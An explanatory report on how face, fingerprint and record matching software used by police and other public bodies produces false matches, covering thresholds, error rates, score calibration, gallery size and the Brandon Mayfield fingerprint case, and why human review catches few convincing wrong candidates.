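# Errors in automated face, fingerprint and record matching by public bodies, and the limits of human review

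## What automated matching is and where public bodies use it

Automated matching is the use of software to compare two face images, fingerprints or personal records and assess whether they belong to the same person. Police forces use it to identify people in CCTV footage, border agencies use it to check travellers against their passports, and benefit offices use it to link a claim with other files about the claimant. A match can lead to an arrest, a refusal or a stopped payment. In police work, a trained member of staff reviews the results before anyone acts on them, and the authorities present this review as a main safeguard against error.

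### From a camera still to a name

All police forces in England and Wales make retrospective facial recognition searches, which are run after an event, usually with an image from CCTV, a phone or social media. The Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition* (2025), a public guide from Britain's interior ministry, gives the example of a man who followed a woman when she got off a bus. Police matched CCTV footage of him to a custody photograph taken fourteen years earlier and arrested him within 48 hours.

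An investigator starts such a search with a still of a person the police want to identify. The investigator sends this image, called the probe, to a colleague trained to use the system, who uploads it. The software compares the probe with a gallery, a store of images of known people. In a national search in the UK, the gallery consists of photographs that police took of people in custody. For each comparison, the software produces a similarity score, which is higher the more alike the software measures the two faces to be. The old custody photograph of the man from the bus might score 0.91 against the CCTV still, and a stranger's photograph 0.34.

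The software then returns a candidate list of the highest-scoring images, best first. Two settings limit its length, according to the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), a test of the software behind the UK's national police search. One is a maximum number of candidates, say 50. The other is the threshold, the score above which the system reports a possible match. With the threshold at 0.80, the man from the bus stays on the list and the stranger drops off. The laboratory allowed up to 200 candidates per search in its test and noted that lists in operational use may be somewhat shorter. If the operator sets no threshold, the list is practically never empty, because some images always score highest. A search for a man whom the police have never photographed then returns a full list of other people.

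The reviewer then compares the probe by eye with the system's candidates and accepts one or rejects them all. In the British system, the reviewer is the trained operator. An accepted candidate goes to the investigator, who compares the two faces again, considers the other evidence and decides whether to make more enquiries, arrest the person or drop the lead. The software cuts millions of images down to a list for the reviewer, who cuts it down to one face, so the investigator receives a name that a colleague has already approved.

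A one-to-many search compares one probe with a whole gallery of stored records to find out who someone may be. A one-to-one check compares the probe with a single stored record to test an identity that the person claims, as when a phone unlocks by recognising its owner's face. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), a guide to the US standards institute's face recognition tests, explains that searching is harder because the software must assign a low score to every entry in the gallery when the person in the probe is absent from it.

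### False matches, missed matches and the threshold

Matching software makes two kinds of error. In a false match, it reports two different people as the same person, for example by matching a CCTV still of an attacker to a photograph of his cousin. In a missed match, it reports two images of the same person as different people. The attacker's fourteen-year-old custody photograph, for example, might score just under the threshold, so the reviewer would never see it.

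Testers measure false matches in two ways. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of image pairs showing two different people that score above the threshold. If ten out of a million such pairs do, the FMR is 0.001%. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of searches for people absent from the gallery that still return someone above the threshold. If 27 out of 1,000 such searches do, the FPIR is 2.7%. Each search compares one image with every image in the gallery, so a system with a very low FMR can still have an FPIR high enough for a police force to notice.

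Raising the threshold lowers the number of false matches and increases the number of missed ones. The National Physical Laboratory measured both kinds of error on the same software. It ran 3,513 searches for people who had a photograph in a gallery of about 180,000 images, and 3,914 searches for people who did not. The table converts the laboratory's percentages into errors per 1,000 searches of each kind.

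| Threshold | Person absent from the gallery: searches that return a false match | Person present in the gallery: searches that miss them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 326 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 131 | 5 |
| 0.80 | 27 | 10 |
| 0.85 | 2 | 26 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 81 |

Raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.90 removes all 326 false matches but also 79 correct ones. Which row is best depends on how much harm each kind of error does and on who will look at the results. NIST considers ranked lists without a threshold suitable for police investigations, where people judge the candidates, and thresholds suitable for uses such as aircraft boarding, where false matches must be rare and staff seldom step in.

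The laboratory conditions made matching easier for the software. The 401 volunteers came from agencies for actors and extras and from the Police Cadets, most of the photographs were good, and the gallery was about a hundredth of the size of the national one. The zero in the bottom row means that none of the 3,914 searches produced a false match, but it doesn't guarantee that future searches won't.

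The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of this test states that, at the setting police use, the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches if that person is in the gallery. It does not give the false positive identification rate (FPIR) at that setting, which is the share of searches for an absent person that return somebody. In the laboratory's results, the hit rate reaches 99% only at thresholds of about 0.80 and below, where the FPIR is at least 2.7%.

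After the laboratory found in 2024 that the national system produced more false matches for some demographic groups, police chiefs raised the threshold, and both false and correct matches fell. Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*, a trade-press account of a 2026 inspection, reports that the National Police Chiefs' Council told chief constables of the change in November 2024, then lowered the threshold later that month after feedback from forces.

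### How much public bodies use it

The UK's national searches run on the Police National Database, a shared intelligence system launched in 2011. It draws on the records of all 43 forces in England and Wales, the Scottish and Northern Irish police, the National Crime Agency and others, and has offered face search since 2013. The Home Office says the gallery holds about 19 million custody images and is searched around 25,000 times a month. The gallery must contain fewer people than images, because police photograph some people at several arrests. The laboratory's sample of London custody photographs, for example, held about 180,000 images of about 116,000 people.

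Official counts differ a little. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, gives 16.5 million facial records and 252,798 retrospective searches in 2024, or about 21,000 a month. The inspection that Biometric Update describes found more than 300,000 search requests a year, in line with the Home Office's monthly figure, so use has probably grown. Use also varies widely between forces. Two forces made over 25,000 requests in the year to March 2026, while several made fewer than a thousand.

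Most retrospective facial searches may produce no positive match or lead. In Scotland, the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* counted 81 positive matches or leads from 4,006 searches, about 2%. That total includes searches of a separate database of child abuse images, and the rate may differ elsewhere in the UK. If other forces have a similar rate, reviewers mostly examine candidates and reject them.

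Florida has one of the longest-running facial recognition systems in American policing. The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office introduced it in 2002, according to a procedure of the Cocoa Beach Police Department, one of the agencies that share it. Biometric Update's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* reports that the present version, FACESNXT, holds about 15 million mugshots and about 25 million driver's licence photographs, and that 221 local, state and federal agencies have access to it. People enter the UK gallery through a police station, but Florida's also includes people who simply hold a driver's licence, so the system can falsely match someone who has never had any dealings with the police.

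British police also search faces on the spot. In live facial recognition, cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist of people the police want to find, and an officer compares the two images when the system raises an alert. Thirteen forces had used it by November 2025, according to the Home Office factsheet *Police use of facial recognition* (2025). Some officers carry a phone app that searches for a match to someone who cannot or will not give a name. The factsheet lists two Welsh forces as users, and the app has since spread. Merseyside Police told Liberty Investigates that it used the app on 125 officers' phones in one pilot area (*Police expand use of facial recognition apps*).

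A fingerprint database search works like a retrospective face search. Software compares a print from a crime scene with stored prints and lists the closest for an examiner. An automated border gate makes a one-to-one check of the traveller's face against the passport photograph. Record matching compares names, birth dates, addresses and similar details across files, so that an office can link, for example, a benefit claim with a tax record. A false match between records attaches one person's history to another person.

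### Intelligence, evidence and the person who decides

British police may not treat a face match as proof of who someone is. The Home Office describes search results as "not evidential" and classes them as intelligence, meaning information that tells investigators where to look. A match does not meet the legal requirements for identification evidence, so investigators must look for independent evidence of identity before they act. This corroboration could come from a witness who knows the suspect or a payment record that places him on the bus. Comparing the same two photographs again does not count, because it relies only on the match itself.

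American agencies with access to FACESNXT work under similar rules. The North Miami Police Department's policy, *Face Analysis Comparison and Examination System Next*, treats results as investigative leads and makes officers responsible for the final decision on identity. The Pinellas sheriff's office goes further, saying in response to a lawsuit against it and the Jacksonville Beach Police Department that results "are never 'matches'".

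The Home Office concludes from this that facial recognition is "not automated decision making", since officers and trained operators always decide what to do with a suggested match. That accurately describes who orders an arrest, but it leaves out that the software selects the few images a reviewer will see from some 19 million. The reviewer has no practical way to examine the rest. The National Physical Laboratory points out that a false match can turn someone in the gallery into a potential suspect. That person's part in the investigation starts with the software's ranking.

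The rule also works only if the people who apply it know it. The Home Office surveyed 779 users of the Police National Database in 2026, and Biometric Update reports that roughly a third of officers were wrong or unsure about whether a match meets the legal requirement for evidence of identification. The respondents made up 13% of eligible users, so the true share could be higher or lower, but one would expect people with access to the system to know the rule better than most. *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, a report by HMICFRS, the police inspectorate for England and Wales, found that some less experienced investigators did not always understand that they had to corroborate a match. Police in Florida have wrongly arrested people after false matches.

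Even a reviewer who knows the rule has little information to work with. The candidate list ranks faces, perhaps with scores. NIST warns against reading a similarity score as the probability of a match. For example, a score of 0.85 does not mean an 85% chance that two photographs show the same person. Developers choose their own scales, some from 0 to 1 and others from 300 to 10,000, and the meaning of a given score can change between versions of a product. The reviewer also cannot tell from the score which facial features produced it, or whether the right person is in the gallery.

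The National Physical Laboratory tested the software alone and excluded the operators' review from its evaluation. Its figure of over 99% therefore describes how often the system finds a person who is there to be found. The reviewer has to notice when the person is not there. The official accuracy figures do not cover how often reviewers can catch a wrong match, or what they can know about how the software arrived at it.

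## How software turns two images into a score

Face recognition software compares two photographs by reducing each one to a list of numbers and measuring how closely the lists agree.

### From photograph to template

The software first finds the face in the image, then locates landmarks on it, typically the eyes, the nose and the corners of the mouth. It rotates, scales and crops the picture so that these points fall in the same place in every picture. If the man from the bus tilted his head in the CCTV still, the rotation makes his face upright.

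A neural network, a program with millions of adjustable values, then converts the cropped face into a list of numbers. Engineers call this list an embedding, and the stored version a template. *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (Kim, Jain and Liu, 2025) explains that systems search the templates, and that some also keep the photographs so a person can check the result.

*Frankenstein in the Pipeline* (2026) traces how much information each step removes in a system built on ArcFace, a widely used published method. A surveillance image starts with about 2 million pixel values. Detection locates five facial landmarks, alignment reduces the image to a crop of 12,544 pixels (112 by 112), and the network turns the crop into a template of 512 numbers. Comparing this template with another produces a single score. Commercial products may use more or fewer numbers, but they work on the same principle.

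A template of 512 numbers is about 2 kilobytes. At that size, templates for all 19 million images in the UK's police gallery would take up about 40 gigabytes, less than many phones can store.

### Comparing two templates

A template is a vector, which one can picture as an arrow pointing in some direction. Two arrows that point the same way represent faces that the network treats as alike. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between them:

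S = (x · y) / (‖x‖ × ‖y‖)

Here x · y means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products, and ‖x‖ and ‖y‖ are the lengths of the arrows. The score is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

Suppose templates had three numbers instead of 512. The CCTV still gives x = (2, 1, 2) and the old custody photograph gives y = (1, 2, 2). Multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the results gives 2×1 + 1×2 + 2×2 = 8. Each arrow has length √9 = 3, so the score is 8 / (3 × 3), or about 0.89. A stranger's photograph with the template (2, −2, 1) scores 4 / 9, or about 0.44, against the CCTV still.

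Unrelated arrows often point in similar directions when each has only three numbers, but with 512 numbers, two random arrows are almost always close to a right angle. Even a modest cosine can therefore be a sign of real resemblance. The surveillance system in *City Sentinel* (2026) reports a match at any cosine above 0.35, a threshold its developers chose by experiment. This threshold cannot be compared with the National Physical Laboratory's thresholds of 0.70 to 0.90, which are for a different product with its own scale.

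### How training arranges the faces

Developers train the network on photographs labelled by person. The largest public training set that Kim and colleagues list has 42 million images of 2 million people. Its makers collected the images from the web and used software for much of the labelling, so some labels may be wrong.

One early method trains the network on three photographs at a time, two of the same person and one of somebody else. The training program adjusts the network's values a little whenever the two templates of the same person are not closer to each other than to the other person's template by a set margin. Repeating this over a very large number of examples gradually moves templates of the same person together and templates of different people apart.

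ArcFace does this with angles. Each person in the training set has a central direction, and a photograph's template should point closer to its own person's centre than to anyone else's. To make the task harder during training, the program adds a margin to the angle between the photograph and the right centre. Suppose a photograph lies 40° from its own centre and 60° from the nearest other one, so it is already closer to the right centre. With a margin of 30°, the program treats the 40° as 70°, which is more than 60°, and keeps adjusting the network. The photograph passes only when it is within 30° of its own centre or the other centre has moved far enough away.

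The people in a police gallery don't have to be in the training set. The network applies the same calculation to any new face and usually places photographs of the same person close together. But nothing guarantees that it will place two people far apart if neither was in the training set. Twins, relatives and unrelated look-alikes can end up close together, and a search then returns a false match with a high score.

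### Why no number stands for a nose

Training depends only on the angles between whole templates, so nothing in it makes a particular number in a template describe a particular feature, such as the nose or a scar. A reviewer therefore cannot rely on the numbers to show which features produced the score. If someone rotated all the templates in a gallery together, the individual numbers would change and every score would stay the same.

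Rubab, Tong and Ross (2026), in *Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks*, took templates from ArcFace and searched for the same people among templates from AdaFace, a separately trained network. On a set of frontal celebrity photographs, the right person came top in 0.57% of searches, about what guessing would achieve. After the researchers centred the templates and applied a single rotation, which they had worked out from photographs of other people, the figure rose to 98.5%. Two other pairs of networks reached only about 77% on the same photographs. ArcFace and AdaFace, at least, had arranged the faces in much the same way but along different axes, so the 40th number in an ArcFace template had no particular connection with the 40th in an AdaFace template.

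Parde, Hill and colleagues (2020), in *Single Unit Status in Deep Convolutional Neural Network Codes for Face Identification*, randomly deleted numbers from the 512-number templates that one network produced for 3,531 people. They then measured how often two images of the same person scored higher than images of two different people, where guessing gives 50%. The full templates came close to 100%. With only 16 numbers left the figure was 95%, and with two it was 72%, whichever numbers the researchers kept. Each of the 512 numbers carried substantial information about identity and much less about the person's gender and the angle of the head.

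Some units in a face network do track features a person could name. *Face Attributes as Cues for Deep Face Recognition Understanding* (2021) found that, for each visible attribute it tested, the best single unit predicted the attribute almost as well as a whole layer did, with a gap of less than 6 percentage points. But a unit that predicts whether a man has a beard may also respond to other things, and finding such a unit does not show how much the beard added to the score of a particular pair.

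The cosine is a sum of 512 products. The software could print all of them, but the reviewer could not relate any of them to the photographs. Kim and colleagues describe how networks merge scars, expression and age into one opaque template. If the custody photograph shows a scar that the man in the CCTV image seems to lack, the reviewer cannot tell whether the score already reflects the difference. Researchers are trying to make face comparison more explainable.

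### Fingerprints have features that people can check

Traditional fingerprint software works with features that an examiner can point to. According to *LEADER* (2026), a paper on fingerprint analysis, these are mainly minutiae, the points where a ridge ends or splits in two. The software cleans up the image, converts it to black and white, thins each ridge to a traceable line and marks where the lines end or fork. It then looks for a stored print with a similar arrangement of marks.

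An examiner can check each mark the software places, and discount a fork marked where the print shows only a smudge. *Revisiting Handcrafted Minutiae Detection* (2026), which presents an open-source program of this kind, argues that such methods suit the courts because they follow the explicit procedure of human examiners and anyone can audit them. Face examiners also work with named features. *Do evaluative statements in facial identification overstate the strength of the evidence?* describes how they compare the shape and position of parts such as the nose and ears, and look for scars and tattoos. But the template that face recognition software produces contains nothing that corresponds to this list of features.

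Seeing the marks does not tell an examiner how the software weighs them, and a vendor can keep its scoring formula secret. Marks are hard to find in the faint, partial prints left at crime scenes, and developers increasingly use neural networks to find them. Some newer systems turn the whole print into a template much like a face template. *LatentPrintFormer* (2025) describes one that makes over 2.5 million comparisons per second. With such a system, an examiner can still compare the two prints ridge by ridge, but the score no longer comes from a list of marks that the examiner can check.

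### Why a score is not a probability

The cosine depends only on the two images, but the probability that they show the same person also depends on facts outside them, such as how many other people could have been on that bus and whether a payment record places the suspect there.

A score can still count as evidence, but only if we know how often it occurs among pairs of images of the same person and among pairs of images of different people. *Interpol review of forensic image and video analysis, 2022-2025* (Geradts, van Lierop and Kombrink, 2026) states that a face score has no forensic meaning until an examiner has calibrated it. To do this, the examiner runs many pairs of each kind through the same software and compares the two distributions of scores. The table shows invented results for a million pairs of each kind.

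| Score | Same-person pairs | Different-person pairs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.30 | 4,000 | 990,000 | 0.004 |
| 0.30 to 0.40 | 16,000 | 9,500 | 1.7 |
| 0.40 to 0.50 | 80,000 | 480 | 170 |
| 0.50 to 0.60 | 200,000 | 20 | 10,000 |
| 0.60 and above | 700,000 | 0 | not measurable |

Some pairs of photographs of the same person score below 0.30, and a few pairs showing different people score above 0.50. No threshold separates the two groups completely, so moving it to reduce one kind of error increases the other.

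The last column is the likelihood ratio:

LR = p(score | same person) / p(score | different people)

The vertical bar means "given that". A ratio of 10,000 means such a score is 10,000 times as probable if the images show one person as if they show two. A ratio of 1 would mean the score is equally probable either way, so it would not help the examiner. In the last row, for scores of 0.60 and above, the sample contains no different-person pairs, so the examiner would be dividing by zero. In practice, examiners fit a smooth curve to the data. *Improved likelihood ratios for face recognition in surveillance video* (Macarulla Rodriguez, Geradts and colleagues, 2024) used logistic regression, a standard statistical method, for this step.

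To get from the likelihood ratio to a probability, one needs the odds that the suspect was the man on the bus before anyone looked at the score. These are the prior odds, and the rule is simple:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

Suppose the police have no other evidence and the man could be any of about a million people, so the prior odds for a given suspect are 1 to 1,000,000. If the score gives a likelihood ratio of 10,000, the posterior odds are 10,000 × 1/1,000,000, or 1 to 100. The probability that the suspect is the right man is still only about 1%.

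Counting people makes this less surprising. At the rates in the table, about 20 of the million innocent strangers would score between 0.50 and 0.60. The right man has a 20% chance of scoring in that range, so he counts as 0.2 of a person, and the ratio of 0.2 to 20 is 1 to 100.

Now suppose that a payment record and a witness narrow the field to about a hundred people, without anyone having used the face match to find them. The prior odds are 1 to 100 and the same score gives posterior odds of 100 to 1, a probability of about 99%. The photographs and the score have not changed. This is the statistical case for corroboration, and it also shows why the software cannot do the investigator's part of the work. (The size of the gallery matters too, because a search picks out the highest scores from a very large number of comparisons.)

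### What a likelihood ratio leaves out

Even a calibrated ratio depends on the pairs used to calibrate it. If the different-person pairs include many comparisons of young women with old men, different people will look easier to tell apart than they are, and the ratio for a match between two young men will be too high. NIST therefore advises testers to compare people of similar age, sex and ethnicity. Macarulla Rodriguez and colleagues tried calibrating with pairs that resembled the case images in quality and in attributes such as head angle and glasses.

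A ratio based on scores also doesn't reflect how unusual a face is. Two pairs of photographs may both score 0.55, one because the faces share a rare combination of features and the other because both faces are ordinary. The rare combination should be stronger evidence, since fewer strangers would have it, but the calibration gives both pairs the same ratio. Vergeer (2026), in *Feature-Based Likelihood Ratios for Forensic Science*, explains that a ratio calculated from the measurements themselves would keep this information, but that good statistical models of such measurements are hard to build. His improved model, for glass fragments, did 1.5 times worse on the main performance measure than the best available system, which lacks the direct interpretation of a ratio calculated from measurements.

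### Why "93 percent" misleads

Some software shows the score as a percentage, such as the 93 percent in the case of Robert Dillon, whom police in Florida wrongly arrested. A "93 percent match" may not mean a 93 percent chance that the software has found the right person, although most people would read it that way.

A developer could, for example, stretch the cosine scale from −1 to 1 over the range from 0 to 100. A cosine of 0.86 would then appear as 93 percent, and two templates at right angles, with no measured resemblance, would appear as a "50 percent match". A different formula could show the pair with the 0.86 cosine as 71 or 99 percent. All these formulas could rank the candidates in the same order, but none of the percentages would be a probability.

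A likelihood ratio can be misread in a similar way, by mistaking the chance that a stranger would score this high for the chance that the suspect is a stranger. In the bus example, where 20 strangers in a million score in the same range, the first chance was 1 in 50,000 and the second was 99%.

### Different algorithms make different mistakes

Reviewers can't easily make up for all this by learning from experience what the software tends to get wrong, because the mistakes depend on the product. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, ran four commercial face recognition algorithms on the same collection of 2,290 good-quality photographs. The four were about equally accurate, and each missed no more than 1% of same-person pairs at every setting in the study.

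For each algorithm, the researchers picked nine high-scoring pairs of different people, three from each of three ranges of strictness. The four lists of nine contained 33 different pairs, and only three pairs appeared on more than one list. This probably overstates the disagreement, since a pair that just missed one algorithm's list could still have scored above its threshold. Even so, each algorithm was worst at telling apart a mostly different set of faces.

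This fits what Rubab and colleagues found. Networks can arrange faces in broadly the same way and still differ in which few pairs of strangers, out of millions, they place close enough together to cause false matches.

The differences also affected the people checking the results. Edakoth and colleagues' untrained reviewers accepted false matches as the same person at rates that varied nearly twofold between algorithms. A police force that replaces its software with an equally accurate product may therefore give its reviewers a harder job, and it could not tell this from accuracy figures for the software alone.

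## Why large searches return convincing wrong candidates

Even very rare errors add up when a search covers the 19 million images in the UK's national police gallery. The wrong candidates it returns are also the people who look most like the person in the probe image.

### How the error rate grows with the gallery

When the software compares the CCTV still of the man from the bus with a stranger's photograph, its chance of avoiding a false match is 1 minus the false match rate (FMR). If the gallery holds N images, none of them shows the man and the comparisons are independent of one another, the chance of getting all N right is (1 − FMR)^N. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is what remains:

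FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N

The expected number of false matches per search is the number of images searched multiplied by the false match rate (FMR). With 19 million images and an FMR of one in a million, that is 19. The chance of getting none is about 1 in 180 million, so almost every search for a person who isn't in the database returns somebody. With an FMR of one in a billion, the expected number falls to 0.019, and the share of such searches that return at least one false match (the false positive identification rate, or FPIR) falls to about 1.9%, or one in 53.

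| Gallery | Images | FPIR if the FMR is one in a million | FPIR if the FMR is one in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small watchlist | 4,000 | 0.4% | 0.0004% |
| National Physical Laboratory's test gallery | 180,000 | 16% | 0.02% |
| UK national police gallery | 19 million | almost 100% | 1.9% |
| Florida's FACESNXT | 40 million | almost 100% | 3.9% |

An FMR of one in a million would be excellent for unlocking a phone, but to keep the FPIR at 1% in the UK gallery, the software would need an FMR of about one in 1.9 billion. Testers can hardly measure a rate that low. The laboratory's 3,914 searches for absent people amounted to only about 700 million comparisons.

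### Where the formula fails

Comparisons in a real gallery are not independent. Some people appear in it several times, and a probe that falsely matches one picture of a man will probably match his other pictures too. This does not change the expected number of false matches per search, but it concentrates them in fewer searches, so the FPIR is lower than the formula gives.

The FMR also varies from pair to pair. NIST illustrates this with an invented gallery of 20,000 women and 80,000 men. The software falsely matches two women once in 100,000 comparisons and two men once in 10 million, and it never matches a woman with a man. A search for a woman who isn't in the gallery returns 0.20 false matches on average, and its FPIR is 18%. For a man who isn't in the gallery, the FPIR is 0.8%. A single average FMR would hide that the search for a woman is over 20 times as likely to return a stranger,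 even though women make up only a fifth of the gallery.

Some products link each template to similar ones in advance, and a search follows the links towards the probe, skipping most of the gallery instead of making N separate comparisons. Others adjust each score in light of the other scores in the same search. In NIST's illustration, the top score rises from 9.81 to 10 while the next two fall from 6.63 and 6.02 to 5.03 and 4.82. NIST says that with some of these designs the false positive identification rate (FPIR) may stay flat as the gallery grows. But a score may then no longer depend only on the two photographs, so the same pair can score differently in two galleries.

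A false positive rate measured in an official test may not apply to a larger gallery. At a threshold of 0.80, the National Physical Laboratory measured a false positive identification rate (FPIR) of 2.7% with 180,000 images. With 19 million images, the same threshold would give an FPIR of about 94% if the comparisons were independent, or near 2.7% if the software fully corrected for gallery size. Finding where the real figure lies between these would require a test with a gallery of the full size.

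Operators can also compensate by raising the threshold. NIST describes how developers tabulate the expected FPIR for each threshold and gallery size, so a customer with a larger gallery can choose a higher threshold. A force that adds millions of photographs to its gallery therefore has to accept more false matches or miss more true ones, unless the software improves.

### When the wanted person is not in the gallery

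Police searches have traditionally had no threshold, meaning no minimum similarity score, so they return a full list of candidates even when the person sought is not in the gallery. If he is in the gallery, a list of 50 will probably contain him and 49 strangers. If he is not, all 50 are strangers, and the reviewer has to reject every one to find that out. NIST gives such a system a false positive identification rate of 100% and notes that ruling out the candidates takes human investigation, which can include information other than photographs.

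A search with a high threshold usually returns nothing when the person is not in the gallery. An empty list gives the investigator reason to look elsewhere, but it doesn't prove that the person is absent, because the search may have missed them.

When a search with a high threshold returns the wrong person, that person is a close look-alike, because anyone less similar would have scored below the threshold. NIST gives the example of an identical twin. A high threshold therefore makes wrong candidates rarer but, on average, harder to recognise as wrong.

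### Why the share of wrong results depends on who is searched for

An investigator who has just received a name needs to know what share of returned names are wrong, which the FPIR does not measure. That share depends on how often the people in the probes are in the gallery.

Take a system that finds 99% of the people who are in the gallery and has an FPIR of 5%. If p is the share of probes whose subject is in the gallery, then among the searches that return someone, the share that concern an absent person is:

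0.05 × (1 − p) / [0.05 × (1 − p) + 0.99 × p]

The table works this out for 10,000 searches.

| People in the gallery | Searches that find them | Searches for absent people that return a stranger | Share of returns that concern an absent person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 (half) | 4,950 | 250 | 5% |
| 1,000 (one in ten) | 990 | 450 | 31% |
| 200 (one in fifty) | 198 | 490 | 71% |

All three rows use the same software. The shares are percentages of searches, and the percentage of returned faces that are wrong is even higher, because a search that finds the right person can also list strangers.

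Forces rarely know p, because they would have to know who was in the probe. Scotland's 2% rate of positive matches or leads suggests p may be low there, but poor images and cautious reviewers would also reduce that figure. A force that starts searching for more minor offences, or for witnesses, could lower p and get a larger share of false leads even with the same software.

NIST contrasts aircraft boarding, where nearly every traveller is in the gallery, with a football stadium, where almost no spectators are on the watchlist. Live facial recognition on a public street is like the stadium case, since it mostly scans people who are not on the watchlist.

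### Two error rates from one trial

The Western Australian Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology* gives the results of a five-month trial in 2026. The cameras stood on or near a marked police vehicle in public places. The force calls its watchlist an "alert list". *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review, quotes an earlier count from the same trial.

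| Count | Faces scanned | Alerts | Incorrect alerts | Incorrect, as a share of faces | Incorrect, as a share of alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim | over 905,000 | 209 | 8 | 0.0009% | 3.8% |
| Final | 1,380,882 | 292 | 9 | 0.00065% | 3.1% |

The force publishes the share of faces its cameras wrongly flagged, about one in 153,000, and describes it as a sign of high accuracy. That figure is relevant to a passer-by, but an officer looking at an alert needs to know the share of alerts that are wrong, which is about one in 32. Eurasia Review argues that police should publish both figures, along with the interventions that follow and any serious errors discovered later.

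Because there were only nine errors, the result is compatible with anywhere from about 1% to 6% of alerts being wrong. Biometric Update's *Western Australia's LFR trial draws criticism over privacy risks, limited consultation* reported that two of 33 early alerts, or 6%, were incorrect. Neither rate measures how many people on the list walked past without setting off an alert.

The trial also shows how much a live system depends on a very low FPIR. Only about one face in 4,900 produced a correct alert. With the 5% FPIR of the earlier example, the cameras would have raised about 69,000 false alerts and fewer than 300 correct ones.

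The small gallery in the Western Australian trial helped limit false matches. The Greek Herald's *Zempilas backs WA facial recognition trial* reported that the alert list had more than 4,000 people on it. If software with the same error rate per comparison searched 19 million images, the formula that assumes independent comparisons would give a false match in about 3% of searches for people not in the gallery.

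The share of alerts that are wrong also depends on how many people in the crowd are wanted. At the Perth Royal Show, the cameras scanned 223,749 faces and raised 15 alerts, one for every 15,000 faces, compared with one for every 4,700 over the whole trial. At the trial's average rate of false alerts per face, one or two of those 15 would be wrong, or about 10%. That share would be higher than for the whole trial, even with equally accurate software, because a smaller proportion of the crowd would be wanted.

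### Why the closest stranger is hard to reject

The difference between the CCTV still and a random custody photograph would usually be obvious to a reviewer. The search removes nearly all of these obvious mismatches before the reviewer sees anything. Yu and Wessler, of the American Civil Liberties Union, a US rights group, point out that the software is working as designed when it returns similar faces, most or all of which belong to other people.

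Suppose one stranger in 100,000 looks enough like the man from the bus to fool a particular reviewer. On random pairs, this reviewer would be right 99.999% of the time. But a gallery of 19 million images would contain about 190 such look-alikes, and they could fill all 50 places on the list if the software ranked faces the way the reviewer does. Software and people don't agree perfectly about who looks alike, so a real list will include some faces that are easy to reject. Still, accuracy on random pairs is a poor guide to accuracy on a candidate list, so experiments on reviewers need to use look-alikes.

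Multiplying the software's error rate by the reviewer's underestimates how often a search ends in a wrong acceptance. Both the software and the reviewer go by resemblance, so a face that misleads one is more likely to mislead the other. Suppose the software returns a stranger in 2% of searches for people who aren't in the database, and reviewers accept 1% of randomly chosen strangers. If the two kinds of mistake were unrelated, 0.02% of those searches would end in a wrong acceptance. Because they are related, the actual rate is likely to be higher.

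A larger gallery produces closer look-alikes. The closest of 1,000 strangers resembles the person sought as closely as about one person in 1,000 would, and the closest of 19 million as closely as about one in 19 million would. Adding photographs makes it more likely that the right person is in the gallery, but it also makes the best wrong candidate more convincing when he isn't.

The search selects candidates for resemblance and little else. A stranger who tops the list has no particular reason to have been at the scene, to live nearby or to know the victim, so looking for corroborating evidence can expose the error.

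### The Mayfield fingerprint

In March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. Spanish police found fingerprints on a bag of detonators and asked the FBI to help identify them. The FBI's database search returned 20 candidates for one of the prints, and an examiner concluded that it belonged to one of them, Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. A second examiner verified the identification and a unit chief agreed.

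The U.S. Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006) describes what followed. The FBI put Mayfield under 24-hour surveillance and arrested him on 6 May as a material witness. On 19 May, an independent expert appointed by the court also attributed the print to him. The same day, Spanish police told the FBI that the print came from Ouhnane Daoud, an Algerian. Mayfield left jail the next day, after two weeks in custody.

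Daoud's prints were not in the database, but the search returned an unusually similar print from Mayfield. According to the Office of the Inspector General, ten of the ridge endings and forks that the examiners used to identify Mayfield later helped other FBI examiners identify Daoud. These points lay in similar positions in both men's prints, with similar numbers of ridges between them. The Office calls such similarity a particular hazard of the database, because a search for the most similar arrangement of points will return the closest non-matches along with any true match.

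A close resemblance can be very rare between two random fingers and still turn up often in a large search. The FBI said the arrest rested on "an extremely unusual confluence of events" (Los Angeles Times, 2006). The Inspector General knew of no systematic study of how rare a resemblance as close as the one in this case is, though anecdotal reports suggested that it was extremely unusual. The office's follow-up, *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011), put the criminal file at over 67 million people, or some 670 million fingers. If only one finger in a billion resembled a given print that closely, a search of all of them would still find at least one such finger about half the time.

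A stricter threshold for matching points would not necessarily have prevented the mistake. The examiners believed they had found at least 15, more than the 12 required in several countries, including Spain, but some of the 15 did not exist. After finding about ten real similarities, the examiners began to read unclear marks in the Madrid print as features they had seen in Mayfield's. They also explained away differences. The whole upper left part of the Madrid print did not match Mayfield's, and they attributed it to a separate touch, possibly by another finger or another person.

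Several members of an expert panel convened by the FBI blamed the mistake on overconfidence in the database. The Inspector General was not persuaded, because the first examiner had searched at least seven other prints from the case without declaring a match, and had chosen Mayfield from a list. This is a reasonable argument that the examiner did not trust the computer blindly, but it gives little reason to rely on human review, since an examiner who regularly rejects the computer's candidates can still accept a wrong one that looks right.

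The four specialists who agreed on the match did not reach their findings independently. All of them examined a print that the search had selected for its similarity, and the last three already knew that the FBI had made an identification or was considering one. The Spanish laboratory reported on 13 April that the prints did not match. Two days later, the FBI restated its confidence without finding out why the laboratory disagreed. The FBI's field investigation had found nothing that specifically linked Mayfield to the bombings.

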